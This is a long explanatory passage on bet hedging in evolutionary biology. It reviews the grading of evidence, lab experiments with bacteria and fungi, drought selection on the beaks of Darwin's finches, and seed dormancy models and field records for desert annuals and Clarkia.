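Simons reviewed the evidence for bet hedging in 2011 and graded it on a scale of six. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists the grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. a description of a trait that might be bet hedging;
2. measurements of how much the relevant conditions vary;
3. evidence that the variability depends on genotype, or a genetic mechanism for it;
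4. known effects of the different phenotypes on fitness;
5. experiments that show a geometric mean advantage in a fluctuating environment;
6. a match between the observed amount of variation and the amount that theory predicts to be best.

The same work applies the scale to fruit flies, which vary in how strongly individuals move towards light. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya, and strains from the two countries keep different levels of variability in the laboratory. This evidence reaches the third grade, and the researchers describe any effect on fitness as speculation. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had used weather records to simulate how flies with different temperature preferences survive and reproduce, and concluded that bet hedging may explain the variation in preferences. The simulation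 makes the idea plausible, but the fitness advantage comes from the model rather than from counts of surviving flies.

According to Yasui, who cites a later review by Hopper, Simons assessed 103 studies and found strong evidence, based on geometric mean fitness, in only 12. The other 91 may still describe real bet hedging. The low count partly reflects how hard the top grades of evidence are to reach, since the fifth requires a competitor without the trait and enough generations to include several bad ones. Still, it means that claims of bet hedging in nature usually rest on an argument that the trait should be beneficial, without a measurement of its benefit.

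### Must the cost be visible?

Yasui thinks that the strict definition makes the evidence for bet hedging look weaker than it is. Reviewers sometimes ask field workers to show that the supposed bet hedger had both a lower arithmetic mean and a higher geometric mean than its competitor over the study. In Yasui's example, genotype A scores 10, 15 and 1 over three generations, and genotype B scores 9, 9 and 7. B has the lower arithmetic mean (8.33 against 8.67) and the higher geometric mean (8.28 against 5.31), so it qualifies. If B scores 9 instead of 7 in the last generation, its arithmetic mean rises to 9 and it no longer qualifies, although the only change is that it copes better with the bad generation.

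Yasui also simulated a risky type against cautious types with a built-in cost, in 2,000 runs of ten generations for each setting. In every setting, the cautious type had both a lower arithmetic mean fitness and a higher geometric mean fitness in at most half of the runs. When many runs showed this pattern, about as many showed the cautious type ahead on both means, so the cost may exist without being observable. Yasui concludes that bet hedging could not evolve under the strict definition, and proposes defining it as any strategy that raises geometric mean fitness and so protects a genotype from extinction in unpredictable conditions.

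In the running example, the complaint about field studies is justified. With crises one year in 20, the insured type is a bet hedger by the strict definition. But about 60% of ten-year studies would contain no crisis, and in those the insured type would do worse on both averages. About 9% would contain two or more crises, and in those it would do better on both. Only the 32% with exactly one crisis would show the textbook pattern. A reviewer who insisted on that pattern would reject a true case about two-thirds of the time.

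But the strict definition concerns expected fitness over the long run, which a ten-year sample only estimates. The insured type spreads in the long run even though most decades don't show the pattern, so Yasui's simulations are evidence against a way of testing for bet hedging, not against the definition. The proposed replacement is also too broad. It would include the frogs that had more offspring on average, if their geometric mean was also higher, and any trait that was better in every year. Yasui welcomes this breadth and calls bet hedging a universal law of biology under the new definition. But a term that covers traits that don't lower expected fitness can't single out those that a short comparison in ordinary years would wrongly reject. It seems better to keep lower expected fitness in the definition and to estimate the reduction from how each type performs in good and bad years and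 how often each kind of year occurs.

### Bet hedging in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set how often bad generations occur. Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, started 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from one ancestor and took them through 16 rounds of growth, alternating between still and shaken broth. In each round they let the bacteria grow until some cells formed colonies that looked different, in a heritable way, from those of the round's founder. They then started the next round from a single colony of the new type and discarded everything else. The common type therefore died out at every change of environment, and a lineage survived only by producing a new type.

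At first, each new type arose by mutation. In two of the 12 lines, though, a genotype evolved whose cells switched at random between having and lacking a sugary capsule, so a single genotype produced two kinds of colony. Both switching lineages lasted until the experiment ended, seven rounds later. None of the control lines, which the team selected for the ancestral appearance, evolved switching. To check that one genotype was responsible, the team twice reduced populations of one of the switchers to a single cell and let them regrow. Both kinds of cell reappeared every time.

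The team then sequenced this switcher's genome and found nine mutations that the original ancestor lacked. The last one changed *carB*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make building blocks of proteins and DNA. Adding this mutation to the immediate ancestor caused switching, and reversing it in the switcher stopped switching. The earlier mutations mattered too. When the team replayed one round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations that started from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 that started from the original one. In the original ancestor, the *carB* mutation still caused switching but reduced fitness.

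The researchers also tested why the switcher had persisted by imposing the same regime on it again, this time without counting the two capsule forms as new types. New genotypes drove it to extinction in every trial, so it had survived because of its switching and had no general growth advantage.

The experiment does not fully test the strict definition. Founding each round from one colony removed competition from faster-growing non-switchers, which Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge would otherwise have eliminated the switcher. The *carB* mutation also raised fitness in the still broth where it arose, so it first became common through an immediate benefit. The experiment shows that random switching can evolve quickly and can save a lineage when the common type always fails, but not whether switching can spread in competition with faster-growing non-switchers.

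Graham, Smith and Simons (2014), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, tested the geometric mean principle more directly, which they say nobody had done before. The fungus's sexual spores can stay dormant, and they used Cohen's 1966 model of annual plants to predict how much dormancy should evolve. If selection maximised arithmetic mean fitness, dormancy should fall to zero whenever bad years were less frequent than good ones. If it maximised geometric mean fitness, dormancy should rise in proportion to the frequency of bad years, as in probability matching.

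The researchers set up five regimes with different frequencies of unpredictable bad years and followed 88 independently evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages. According to Graham and colleagues' summary, the final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years, and it rose or fell as predicted from a range of starting values. The movement in both directions matters because a general effect of laboratory life, such as selection for quick germination, would have pushed all the samples the same way. These results come close to the match between observed and predicted amounts that Simons's sixth grade requires.

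Field biologists rarely know how often bad years occur, and they see each population's history only once. Researchers set that frequency in the fungus experiment and repeated the history many times, and in the bacterial one they removed a single mutation and the trait disappeared. Neither experiment can show that a wild species acquired its trait in the same way. Unpredictable conditions in the laboratory also do not always lead to bet hedging. *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects* describes populations whose embryos faced unpredictable spells without oxygen. The researchers expected mothers to evolve more variation in how much glycogen, an energy store, they gave their eggs, but the variation did not increase and may even have decreased.

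## Darwin's finches: droughts that select on beaks

Field biologists seldom see one wild population pass through several crises. Peter and Rosemary Grant of Princeton University have done so on Daphne Major, an islet of about a third of a square kilometre in the Galápagos, where in 1973 they and their colleagues began to catch, measure and ring the finches every year. Bell (2015) explains in *Every inch a finch* that the islet suits this work because it has no predators, it supports only a few hundred finches in most years, and the birds are so tame that the team could ring almost every one and visit the nests of almost every breeding pair.

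Much of the work concerns the medium ground finch, *Geospiza fortis*, a seed-eater that weighs about 18 grams. All medium ground finches can eat small, soft seeds. The caltrop plant, *Tribulus cistoides*, encloses its seeds in a woody case about 8 millimetres long, which only birds with large beaks can crack or tear open.

### The drought of 1977

In 1977 only 24 millimetres of rain fell on Daphne Major, and the medium ground finches did not breed. By December the island had about a tenth of the seed mass it had in the wet year of 1973, and small, soft seeds made up a smaller share of it. The finches ate more of the hard seeds that remained. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) reports that large seeds rose from 17% of the species' diet in the first months of 1977 to 30% in June.

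Boag and Grant (1981), in *Intense Natural Selection in a Population of Darwin's Finches*, reported that the population fell by 85% during the drought, from about 1,200 birds to about 180. Teaching material from the Open University gives the average beak as 9.2 millimetres before the drought and 9.9 millimetres among the survivors. If 15% of the birds survived, those that died must have averaged about 9.1 millimetres, less than a millimetre below the survivors.

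Biologists express such a difference as a selection differential, which is the survivors' average minus the whole population's average before the deaths, divided by the trait's standard deviation. In 1977 it was about 0.8 for beak size. In most years of the Daphne study, the differentials were below 0.15.

Selection changes the next generation only if offspring inherit the trait. Heritability measures how much of a difference between parents reappears in their young. In Memorial University's *Heritability of beak size in Darwin's Finch (Geospiza)*, parents whose beaks were one millimetre deeper than average had young whose beaks were about 0.9 millimetres deeper than average (a slope of 0.90) in both 1976 and 1978. The male at a nest is not always the father, which can distort this comparison. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (2002), Grant and Grant corrected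 for this and put the heritability of the finches' body and beak measurements between 0.5 and 0.9.

The breeder's equation predicts the change in the next generation by multiplying the selection differential by the heritability. Once the finches were breeding again after the drought, the average beak was about 9.7 millimetres. The survivors had exceeded the old average by 0.7 millimetres, and the population kept 0.5 millimetres of that gain, or about 70%, which fits the measured heritability.

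### Two reversals

In late 1982 an unusually strong El Niño, a warming of the eastern Pacific that brings heavy rain to the Galápagos, reached the islands. Gibbs and Grant (1987), in *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches*, recorded 1,359 millimetres of rain, ten times the previous wet-season maximum. The total mass of seeds grew tenfold, and the share of small seeds rose from 20% to more than 80%. When rain became scarce again, birds with small beaks survived better on the remaining seeds. Selection was weaker than in 1977 and in the opposite direction.

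As the rains of 1982 began, two females and three males of the large ground finch, *G. magnirostris*, settled on Daphne Major and bred. These birds weigh about 30 grams and depend heavily on caltrop. Even a large-beaked medium ground finch takes three times as long as a large ground finch to get a seed out of a caltrop case. Large ground finches were too few to have much effect at first, but by 2003 there were about 350 on the island.

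Little rain fell in 2003 or 2004, and neither medium nor large ground finches bred in either year. In the 1970s, observers had watched eight birds for a few minutes each and seen each one feed from 9 to 22 caltrop cases. In 2004 they watched at least 90 large ground finches for as long, and none got seeds from more than two. By 2005 only 83 medium and 13 large ground finches remained. The Grants' team found 68 dead birds of the two species, all with empty stomachs.

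This time the medium ground finches with large beaks died in greater proportion. The figures below come from Grant and Grant's 2006 paper.

| | 1977 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall in the first drought year of the comparison | 24 mm | 25 mm |
| Large ground finches on the island | 2 to 14 visitors | about 150 residents |
| Medium ground finches in the sample | 219 | 71 |
| Selection differential for beak size, males | +0.80 | −1.02 |
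| Selection differential for beak size, females | +0.74 | −0.92 |

The next generation's beaks were 0.70 standard deviations smaller, a larger change than any in the previous 33 years. The breeder's equation had predicted a change of between 0.66 and 1.00 standard deviations.

Grant and Grant attribute the reversal to competition. The rainfall and the plants on the island were nearly the same in both droughts, but in 2004 the two species had together used up the caltrop that large-beaked birds had lived on in 1977. Birds small enough to live on tiny seeds had another source of food. This explanation is based on comparing two droughts, and the Grants write that only replicated experiments could establish the cause definitively. Still, the feeding observations and the empty stomachs strongly support it.

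A large beak helped medium ground finches survive one drought but made them less likely to survive another with almost the same rainfall. The second drought may not count as a crisis, in the sense defined earlier, for the large ground finch. It nearly wiped out the species on Daphne Major, but the four measured males that survived did not differ detectably in size from the 32 that died.

### The genes behind the beaks

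The birds that survived the 2004–05 drought differed from those that died in their genes as well as their beaks. Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches* presents a 2016 study of a stretch of DNA around the gene *HMGA2*. Finch species with large beaks tend to carry one version of this stretch and species with small beaks another, and medium ground finches carry both. The researchers compared survivors with birds that had died and estimated a selection coefficient of 0.59 against the large version, so a bird with two copies of it was roughly 41% as likely to survive as a bird with two copies of the small version.

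Even selection this severe does not remove a variant quickly. Suppose the two versions are equally common, birds mate at random, and a bird with one copy of each survives at a rate halfway between the other two types. One such drought would reduce the large version from 50% to about 40% of copies, and three in a row, with breeding in between, would reduce it to about 23%. The large version lasts because many of its copies are in birds with one copy of each, which survive fairly well.

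Enbody, Sendell-Price and colleagues (2023) extended the search to the whole genome in *Community-wide genome sequencing reveals 30 years of Darwin's finch evolution*. They sequenced 3,955 finches from Daphne Major and found six places in the genome that together explain 45% of the variation in the medium ground finch's beak size. The most important is a supergene, a block of neighbouring genes inherited as a unit, which contains four genes, including *HMGA2*. The frequencies of variants at these six places shifted abruptly during the drought that changed the birds' beaks.

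Droughts on Daphne Major therefore act on existing variants, which are also old. According to *A supergene and genomic mosaicism are associated with phenotypic evolution* (Sebastianelli Arbelaez, Enbody and colleagues, 2026), the small and large versions of the supergene diverged early in the history of Darwin's finches, which began to diversify one to two million years ago.

### What a large beak costs in wet years

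A large beak is an insurance trait only if it lowers success in ordinary conditions, and there is little evidence that it does. The finches prefer small seeds while these are plentiful, and a large-beaked bird probably handles them less efficiently, so large beaks plausibly lower success in wet years. But the strongest measured selection against large beaks came when food was short, in the dry period after the great rains and again in 2004–05. In earlier analyses, the Grants also found that body and beak form had little influence on lifetime fitness, measured by the number of offspring that survived to breed.

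Selection against large beaks might be important and still be too weak to detect in a single year's data. The 1977 drought favoured large beaks by about 0.8 standard deviations. If heritability stayed the same, opposing selection of only 0.03 standard deviations a year would cancel that in the 27 years from 1977 to 2004. But if 200 birds are alive at the start of a year and 80% survive purely by chance, the survivors' average beak size will typically differ from the original average by about 0.035 standard deviations, more than the 0.03 from selection.

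The thirty-year series does not show a steady disadvantage to large beaks, although decades of data give a better chance of finding one. When the Grants counted only statistically significant episodes, selection had favored larger and smaller medium ground finches equally often. This suggests that the best beak changes from one period to another. It is weak evidence that large-beaked birds have a small disadvantage every year, and nobody has measured one.

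### Why variation persists without bet hedging

The variety of beaks among medium ground finches does not generally come from bet hedging, in which a single genotype would produce young with a random mixture of beaks. If it did, parents' beaks would be poor predictors of their offspring's, but beak traits are highly heritable. The survivors of a drought would also restore the original mixture when they bred, but the shifts after the droughts of 1977 and 2004–05 lasted.

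A genotype for a medium-sized beak might still be a conservative hedge. Suppose that in the calculation above, droughts that favour small beaks alternate with droughts that favour large beaks equally strongly. The equal strength is an assumption, because nobody has measured the effect of the second kind of drought at the supergene. A bird with two copies of the same version has a relative survival of 1 in one drought and 0.41 in the other, a geometric mean of 0.64. A mixed bird, with one copy of each, has 0.705 in both, and so a higher geometric mean. Selection then keeps both versions, because whichever becomes rare occurs mostly in mixed birds.

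This still isn't bet hedging, because the mixed bird gives up nothing on average; the arithmetic mean is 0.705 for all three kinds of bird. The mixed bird also can't pass on its advantage reliably, since half the young of two mixed parents have two copies of the same version. The protection works well only for a gene of large effect, because the mixed bird's advantage shrinks roughly with the square of the gene's effect. Reversals therefore do little to preserve the many genes that each alter the beak slightly.

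Interbreeding can replenish variation that selection removes. Medium ground finches on Daphne Major occasionally mate with cactus finches (*G. scandens*) and with rare immigrant small ground finches (*G. fuliginosa*). Bell's 2015 commentary reports that only a few per cent of offspring are hybrids but that mixed pairs raise as many fledglings as same-species pairs. Grant and Grant (1996) found in *High Survival of Darwin's Finch Hybrids* that after the El Niño of 1982–83 the hybrids survived dry seasons as well as the parent species, and sometimes better.

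Interbreeding has had a much clearer effect on variation in the cactus finch than in the medium ground finch. The variance of the cactus finch's beak shape more than doubled between 1973 and 2001, and most of the increase disappeared when the Grants excluded known hybrids and their offspring with cactus finches. Excluding hybrids made no obvious difference to the medium ground finch. Interbreeding may still return lost variants to that species, but the measurements don't show that its beaks would have become more uniform without it.

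Competition also helped to preserve variation, if the Grants are right about 2004–05. A second severe drought might have favoured large beaks again if the large ground finch had been absent. Instead, the survivors carried more of the variants that the first drought had made rarer. This outcome depended on how many large ground finches happened to be on the island. Only 13 were left by 2005, so a drought in the next few years might have had a different effect.

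### How far the finches can be generalised

The finches on Daphne Major changed repeatedly, but the changes are small compared with the differences between places. Carrión, Raeymaekers and colleagues (2022), in *The terroir of the finch*, compared 4,388 medium ground finches caught between 2003 and 2012 on Daphne Major and at two sites on the much larger island of Santa Cruz. They used partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. For beak size, it was 0.42 for site and 0.01 for year.

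Nearly all the effect of site came from Daphne Major. Beaks there averaged 8.7 millimetres in depth, against about 11.3 at both Santa Cruz sites, and when Carrión and colleagues removed Daphne from the analysis, the figure for site fell to 0.005. The gap between the islands is about five times the shift that followed the 1977 drought. Daphne is drier and has fewer kinds of plants, and Santa Cruz supports large-beaked medium ground finches that Daphne lacks. Droughts on Daphne Major have moved the population back and forth within a narrow range that the island seems to set. The study is therefore better evidence of how variation survives there than of how large differences between populations arise.

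Past beak sizes are also a poor guide to later ones. Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020) report in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* that forecasts from the finches' earlier beak measurements explained about 14% of the variation in later ones. Similar forecasts explained about 90% for the colour forms of a Californian stick insect. Birds tend to hunt whichever form of the insect is common, which pushes the proportions back each year. The finches' beak sizes are hard to forecast because rainfall is hard to forecast. Grant and Boag (1980) note that El Niño years return irregularly, 3 to 14 years apart. Once selection has happened, the next generation is much easier to predict. The Grants found a correlation of 0.83 between the changes they predicted with the breeder's equation and those they observed.

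Short studies can therefore miss much of the pattern. In 2002 the Grants wrote that they would have reached different conclusions if they had stopped after ten years, because by then only the beak size of medium ground finches differed from the start of the study. Measuring the birds only at the beginning and end of the thirty years would have missed the changes in beak size in between.

### Does selection often reverse?

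In *Fluctuating selection*, Bell (2010) argues that selection often reverses direction. Field studies often find strong selection, which should use up inherited variation, yet the average heritability in natural populations is about 0.5. Evolution also looks slower when biologists measure it over longer periods. Frequent reversals would explain both, since populations would change quickly over a few generations and end up near where they began.

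Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson (2009) gave this view wide empirical support in *It's about time*. They collected studies that had measured selection on the same population in several years, and found that its strength and direction often varied. Morrissey and Hadfield (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*. Most of the apparent variation disappeared when they accounted for sampling error, which makes estimates differ from year to year even when selection does not.

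Chance alone can make selection appear to reverse. Suppose a biologist follows 50 animals a year, half survive, and selection always favours larger animals by 0.1 standard deviations. Each year's estimate will have a standard error of about 0.14, so it will have the wrong sign in roughly a quarter of years. Selection will then appear to reverse in more than a third of all pairs of years.

The evidence from the two great droughts on Daphne Major holds up against this objection. By the same calculation, chance would produce a typical error of about 0.08 in the 1977 sample and 0.14 in the 2004–05 sample. The observed differentials were about ten times that error in 1977 and seven times in 2004–05. The evidence for the weaker fluctuations is less secure, because the median differentials in the thirty-year series were between 0.03 and 0.06, about the size of the error in a good year's sample.

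Morrissey and Hadfield suggested that the available data might be poor at revealing reversals in the direction of selection. Most field studies last only a few years, so they will usually miss a drought like that of 1977. Siepielski and colleagues later found that rainfall predicted differences in selection across many species, which sampling error alone would not explain. A reasonable reading is that selection is fairly steady in most populations over most short periods, and that strong reversals occur but are uncommon enough for ordinary studies to miss. Even on Daphne Major, reversals did not appear in every species. The Grants recorded no significant episode that favoured small beaks in the cactus finch over the same thirty years.

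Biologists have observed selection during other extreme events, usually by luck. In 2017 a team led by Colin Donihue had just finished measuring *Anolis scriptus*, a small lizard, on two islets in the Turks and Caicos when Hurricanes Irma and Maria struck. The team returned about six weeks after the first survey. *Hurricane-induced selection on the morphology of an island lizard* (Donihue et al., 2018) compares the 71 lizards measured before the storms with the 93 measured afterwards. The later sample had toepads about 9% larger on the front feet and 6% larger on the hind feet, along with longer forelimbs and shorter thighs. When the team aimed a leaf blower at lizards clinging to a perch, the animals held on with their front feet while their hind legs blew free, which may be why short thighs helped.

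The lizard study compared two samples and did not follow marked individuals as the Grants did, so its evidence for selection is less direct. In 2020 the same researchers looked for the pattern elsewhere and reported that, across 12 island populations of the brown anole and 188 species of anole, lizards tended to have larger toepads where more hurricanes had struck in the previous 70 years. If hurricanes caused this pattern, each storm favours the same kind of lizard and the effects accumulate, whereas the droughts on Daphne Major have favoured different beaks at different times.

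## Seeds that wait: variable dormancy in annual plants

Desert annuals live for a few months and survive the rest of the year only as seeds. On Tumamoc Hill, a protected research site in Tucson, Arizona, the winter annuals germinate after autumn and winter rain, usually between October and January. They flower in early spring and die before the heat and drought of May. A plant that dies before it sets seed therefore contributes nothing to later years.

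Some seeds do not germinate in their first winter and stay alive in the soil for a year or more, forming what biologists call a seed bank. The review *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* explains that dormant seeds do not germinate even when conditions would allow it, though they can do so later. Some dormant seeds die in the soil, and the rest miss a chance to multiply. In *Clarkia xantiana* ssp. *xantiana*, a winter annual of California, buried seeds remain viable for up to 11 years, according to *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns* (Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues, 2023). Surveys in the same paper suggest that some populations survived for up to four years in a row with no plants above ground.

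### How many seeds should germinate

Cohen's 1966 model, which also guided the fungus experiment described earlier, gives the fraction that should germinate. Let *g* be the fraction of seeds that germinate each year, *s* the fraction of dormant seeds that survive to the next year, and *Y* the number of seeds that each germinating seed adds to the next year's seed bank. The number of seeds then multiplies each year by

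(1 − *g*)*s* + *gY*

Suppose that a year is good with probability *p*, and that in a bad year no seedling leaves any seeds. The growth factor is the full expression in a good year and only (1 − *g*)*s* in a bad one. Long-run growth follows the geometric mean, so the best *g* is the one that maximises the average logarithm:

*p* ln[(1 − *g*)*s* + *gY*] + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *g*)*s*]

As *g* rises, the good-year term increases at the rate *p*(*Y* − *s*)/[(1 − *g*)*s* + *gY*], and the bad-year term decreases at the rate (1 − *p*)/(1 − *g*). At the best *g* the two rates are equal, which gives

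*g* = *p* − (1 − *p*)*s*/(*Y* − *s*)

If four years in five are good, 90% of dormant seeds survive each year, and each seedling leaves 20 seeds in a good year, then *g* = 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.9/19.1, or about 0.79. The table compares this fraction with others.

| Fraction germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.45 | 0.45 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
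| 0.79 | 15.99 | 0.19 | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 19.05 | 0.05 | 15.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.00 | 20.00 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |

Keeping 21% of the seeds dormant lowers the arithmetic mean from 16 to about 12.8. But a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first bad year, and it has about a one-in-nine chance of lasting ten years.

When yields are high, the best germination fraction is close to *p*, as in the probability matching described earlier. It falls further below *p* when yields are low or dormant seeds survive well. If each seedling left 2 seeds in a good year instead of 20, the best fraction would be 0.64. When every year is good, the formula gives *g* = 1. Crops are close to this case because farmers sow and tend them every year, and they have largely lost their dormancy.

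The result depends heavily on bad years being total failures. If seedlings left an average of one seed for every five plants in a bad year, and nothing else in the example changed, it would be best for every seed to germinate. The lineage would still shrink by four fifths in a bad year, but one good year would more than make up for the loss. To judge whether dormancy is beneficial, biologists therefore need a good estimate of how often a population fails completely, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

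### The records from Tumamoc Hill

Researchers have followed the winter annuals on Tumamoc Hill since 1982. They visit the plots 7 to 10 days after every autumn and winter rain, map each new seedling and follow it until it dies. Since the winter of 1989–90 they have also collected soil cores after germination has finished, to count the seeds left in the soil. The germination fraction is the number of seedlings divided by the total number of seedlings and remaining seeds. *Within-and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) reports average fractions for 12 species, from 0.09 in *Evax multicaulis*, a small plant in the daisy family, to 0.69 in *Erodium texanum*, a relative of the geranium.

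In 2007 Lawrence Venable of the University of Arizona asked whether such differences between species follow the risks that each species faces. He used 22 years of records for ten species. For each species and year, he multiplied the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce by the number of seeds each survivor produced, and measured how much the result varied between years. Species with more variable success had lower germination fractions, as Cohen's model predicts. Desert Laboratory's summary *Bet hedging seed banks* attributes the variation in success to rainfall during the growing season, to which some species are more sensitive than others. The comparison does not show that any one species has the best germination fraction for its conditions.

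Gremer and Venable made that more demanding comparison in 2014, using 30 years of records. They calculated the best germination fraction for each species with and without competition between seedlings. The calculated fractions tended to be higher than those in the field when competition was left out, and were much closer when it was included.

Competition favours dormancy because it reduces the benefit of germinating in a good year. After a wet year the soil holds many seeds, so the next seedlings are crowded and each produces fewer seeds, while a seed that waits avoids the crowding. If crowding cut the good-year yield in the worked example from 20 seeds to about 1.54, the formula would give a best germination fraction of about 0.52 instead of 0.79. At that yield, a population with the best fraction would just maintain its numbers. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all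 good years are equally crowded.

Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, built both crowding and rainfall into the model. If *n* is the density of seeds in one year, the density in the next is

*gKs*₁*n*/(1 + *agn*) + (1 − *g*)*s*₂*n*

Here *K* is the yield of an uncrowded seedling, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the survival rates of fresh and dormant seeds, and *a* measures how strongly seedlings compete. For each species, Cuello and colleagues used the records to estimate how rainfall affects both the chance of producing any seeds and the number produced.

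With crowding, the best germination fraction for one plant depends on what its neighbours do, so the researchers looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Once the whole population has this germination fraction, rare plants with any other fraction die out. The predicted stable fractions explained 69% of the variance in the observed fractions across ten species, so the model ranked the species roughly correctly. Most predictions were too high, however, which means the model underestimated the share of seeds that stay dormant.

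The survival of dormant seeds had the strongest influence on germination. In *Evax multicaulis*, about 83% of dormant seeds survive the year and only 9% of seeds germinate. In *Monoptilon bellioides*, another member of the daisy family, 27% survive and 67% germinate. Species that reproduce well in dry years germinate more readily, while those that produce unusually many seeds in wet years keep more of them dormant.

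Cuello and colleagues suggest that fewer seeds germinate than their model predicts because it leaves out seed predators, disease, competition between species and variable temperature. Thirty years of rainfall may also include less variation than the species experienced over their evolutionary history. Gremer and colleagues make the same point about their own predictions of germination, which were also often too high. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the Sonoran studies explain the differences between species better than the overall amount of dormancy.

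### Germination guided by rain

A seed might also wait because it has not yet received a signal that the year will be good. If heavy early rain tends to come before a good spring, a seed that germinates only after heavy rain will usually do well. Biologists call this predictive germination, a form of plasticity that could produce low germination fractions without bet hedging.

Adondakis and Venable (2004), in *Dormancy and germination in a guild of Sonoran Desert annuals*, tested how far such signals control the seeds. They exposed seeds of eight species to combinations of summer temperature and rainfall, then tried to germinate them at temperatures and day lengths typical of the early, middle and late season. They repeated the trials on several dates. Many viable seeds did not germinate under any combination. If these seeds only needed the right signal, one of the combinations should have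 made them germinate, unless the experiment left out the signal that mattered.

In the field, both mechanisms seem to operate. Gremer and colleagues found that in all 12 species, the germination fraction tended to be higher in years when seedlings went on to produce more seeds, and the relationship was statistically significant in seven. To measure how much this helped, they simulated populations for 1,500 years, drawing each year at random from the records. One type germinated at its long-term average fraction every year. Another used each year's observed fraction. A third had perfect foresight, so all its seeds germinated in years when germinating was better than staying dormant, and none did in other years.

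For four of the species, the table shows the yearly growth factor of a few plants of one type in a population of another. A factor above 1 means the rare type spreads.

| Species | Average fraction germinating | Varying type among fixed | Fixed type among varying | Perfect foresight among fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Monoptilon bellioides* | 0.67 | 1.45 | 0.71 | 1.53 |
| *Plantago insularis* | 0.54 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.50 |
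| *Evax multicaulis* | 0.09 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.95 |
| *Erodium texanum* | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 1.60 |

In nine of the 12 species, plants whose germination fraction varied with conditions could spread among plants whose fraction was fixed, so the response to conditions was useful. In *Monoptilon* it was nearly as good as perfect foresight. In *Evax* each type could spread when rare, because a rare type escapes some of the competition. In *Erodium texanum* and two other species, the varying type did worse than the fixed type. Those species germinated more in better years on average, but a few years in which many seeds germinated and then failed are enough to cancel the benefit.

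In every species, perfect foresight did better than both the fixed type and the observed variation. Rain is therefore an imperfect guide, and a plant that relied on it completely would sometimes lose all its seedlings. Gremer and colleagues conclude that the desert annuals combine predictive germination with bet hedging.

The plants also spread their risk within a single winter. Seeds germinate in batches after each rain, and early seedlings have more time to grow but are more likely to face a dry spell. In the model, 11 of the 12 species did best by splitting their seedlings between early and late batches. The correlation between the best and observed values was 0.89 for these splits and 0.65 for the fraction of seeds germinating each year.

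### Crowding and competition among siblings

Crowding can favor dormancy alongside bet hedging, as in the Sonoran models, or it can explain dormancy without any bad years. If a plant drops ten seeds into a gap where only one plant can mature, and all ten germinate at once, nine die. If five wait, the gap still fills this year, and the parent has seeds left to compete for the gap next year. Delay is useful here even in a constant climate, because the seeds compete mainly with their siblings.

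*Clarkia xantiana* ssp. *xantiana* seems a good candidate for this kind of competition, since its small seeds have no structures for dispersal and seem to land near their parent. Siegmund and colleagues found signs of crowding in most or all of their populations, both from seed to seedling and from seedling to fruiting plant. But counts of plants in a plot measure competition among all neighbours, related or not. Testing the explanation would require comparing seedlings growing among siblings with seedlings growing among unrelated plants.

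Delayed germination also occurs where bet hedging between years should have little value. When relatives land in spots with different conditions in the same year, the lineage's risk is already spread. *A different model to explain delayed germination* (Metz, Klinkhamer and de Jong, 2009) offers another explanation for stable environments where conditions vary from spot to spot.

*Seasonality and competition select for variable germination behavior in perennials* (ten Brink, Haaland and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of the flora of the south-eastern United States in which annuals were not detectably more likely than perennials to produce distinct types of seed. This raises a similar problem, because an adult perennial that survives a failed year can reproduce later and so has less need of dormant seeds.

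In this model, seeds compete for the space that dead adults leave. Early seeds get a head start if rain continues and die if it does not. A plant should produce both early and late seeds if extra rain increases the advantage of early germination at an accelerating rate, but not too steeply. For example, if each extra unit of rain multiplies that advantage by the same factor, and rainfall varies only a little, about half the seeds should be early, whatever the factor is. In fuller simulations, lower adult survival sometimes led to less spreading of germination, because it reduced competition. Classic bet-hedging theory predicts the opposite, since shorter-lived plants have more need to spread their risk. These results are theoretical, but they show that a mixture of early and late seeds is weak evidence of bet hedging unless biologists also measure how the seeds fare in good and bad years.

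### A test in twenty *Clarkia* populations

Differences between species could reflect traits other than dormancy, so comparing populations of one species is a stricter test. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, studied several populations of *Plantago insularis* along a rainfall gradient. Siegmund and colleagues count this among the studies that did not show that differences between populations were adaptive bet hedging. They suggest that such studies measured variation in the environment rather than in the plants' success.

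Their own study measured success directly in 20 *Clarkia* populations in the southern Sierra Nevada of California, which has a Mediterranean rather than a desert climate. From 2006 to 2020 they counted seedlings in winter and fruiting plants in June in 30 plots per population, and they also counted fruits and seeds. They buried mesh bags of 100 seeds each and dug them up over the next three years to see how many seeds had germinated, survived or died. In every population, fewer than 30% of seeds germinated on average.

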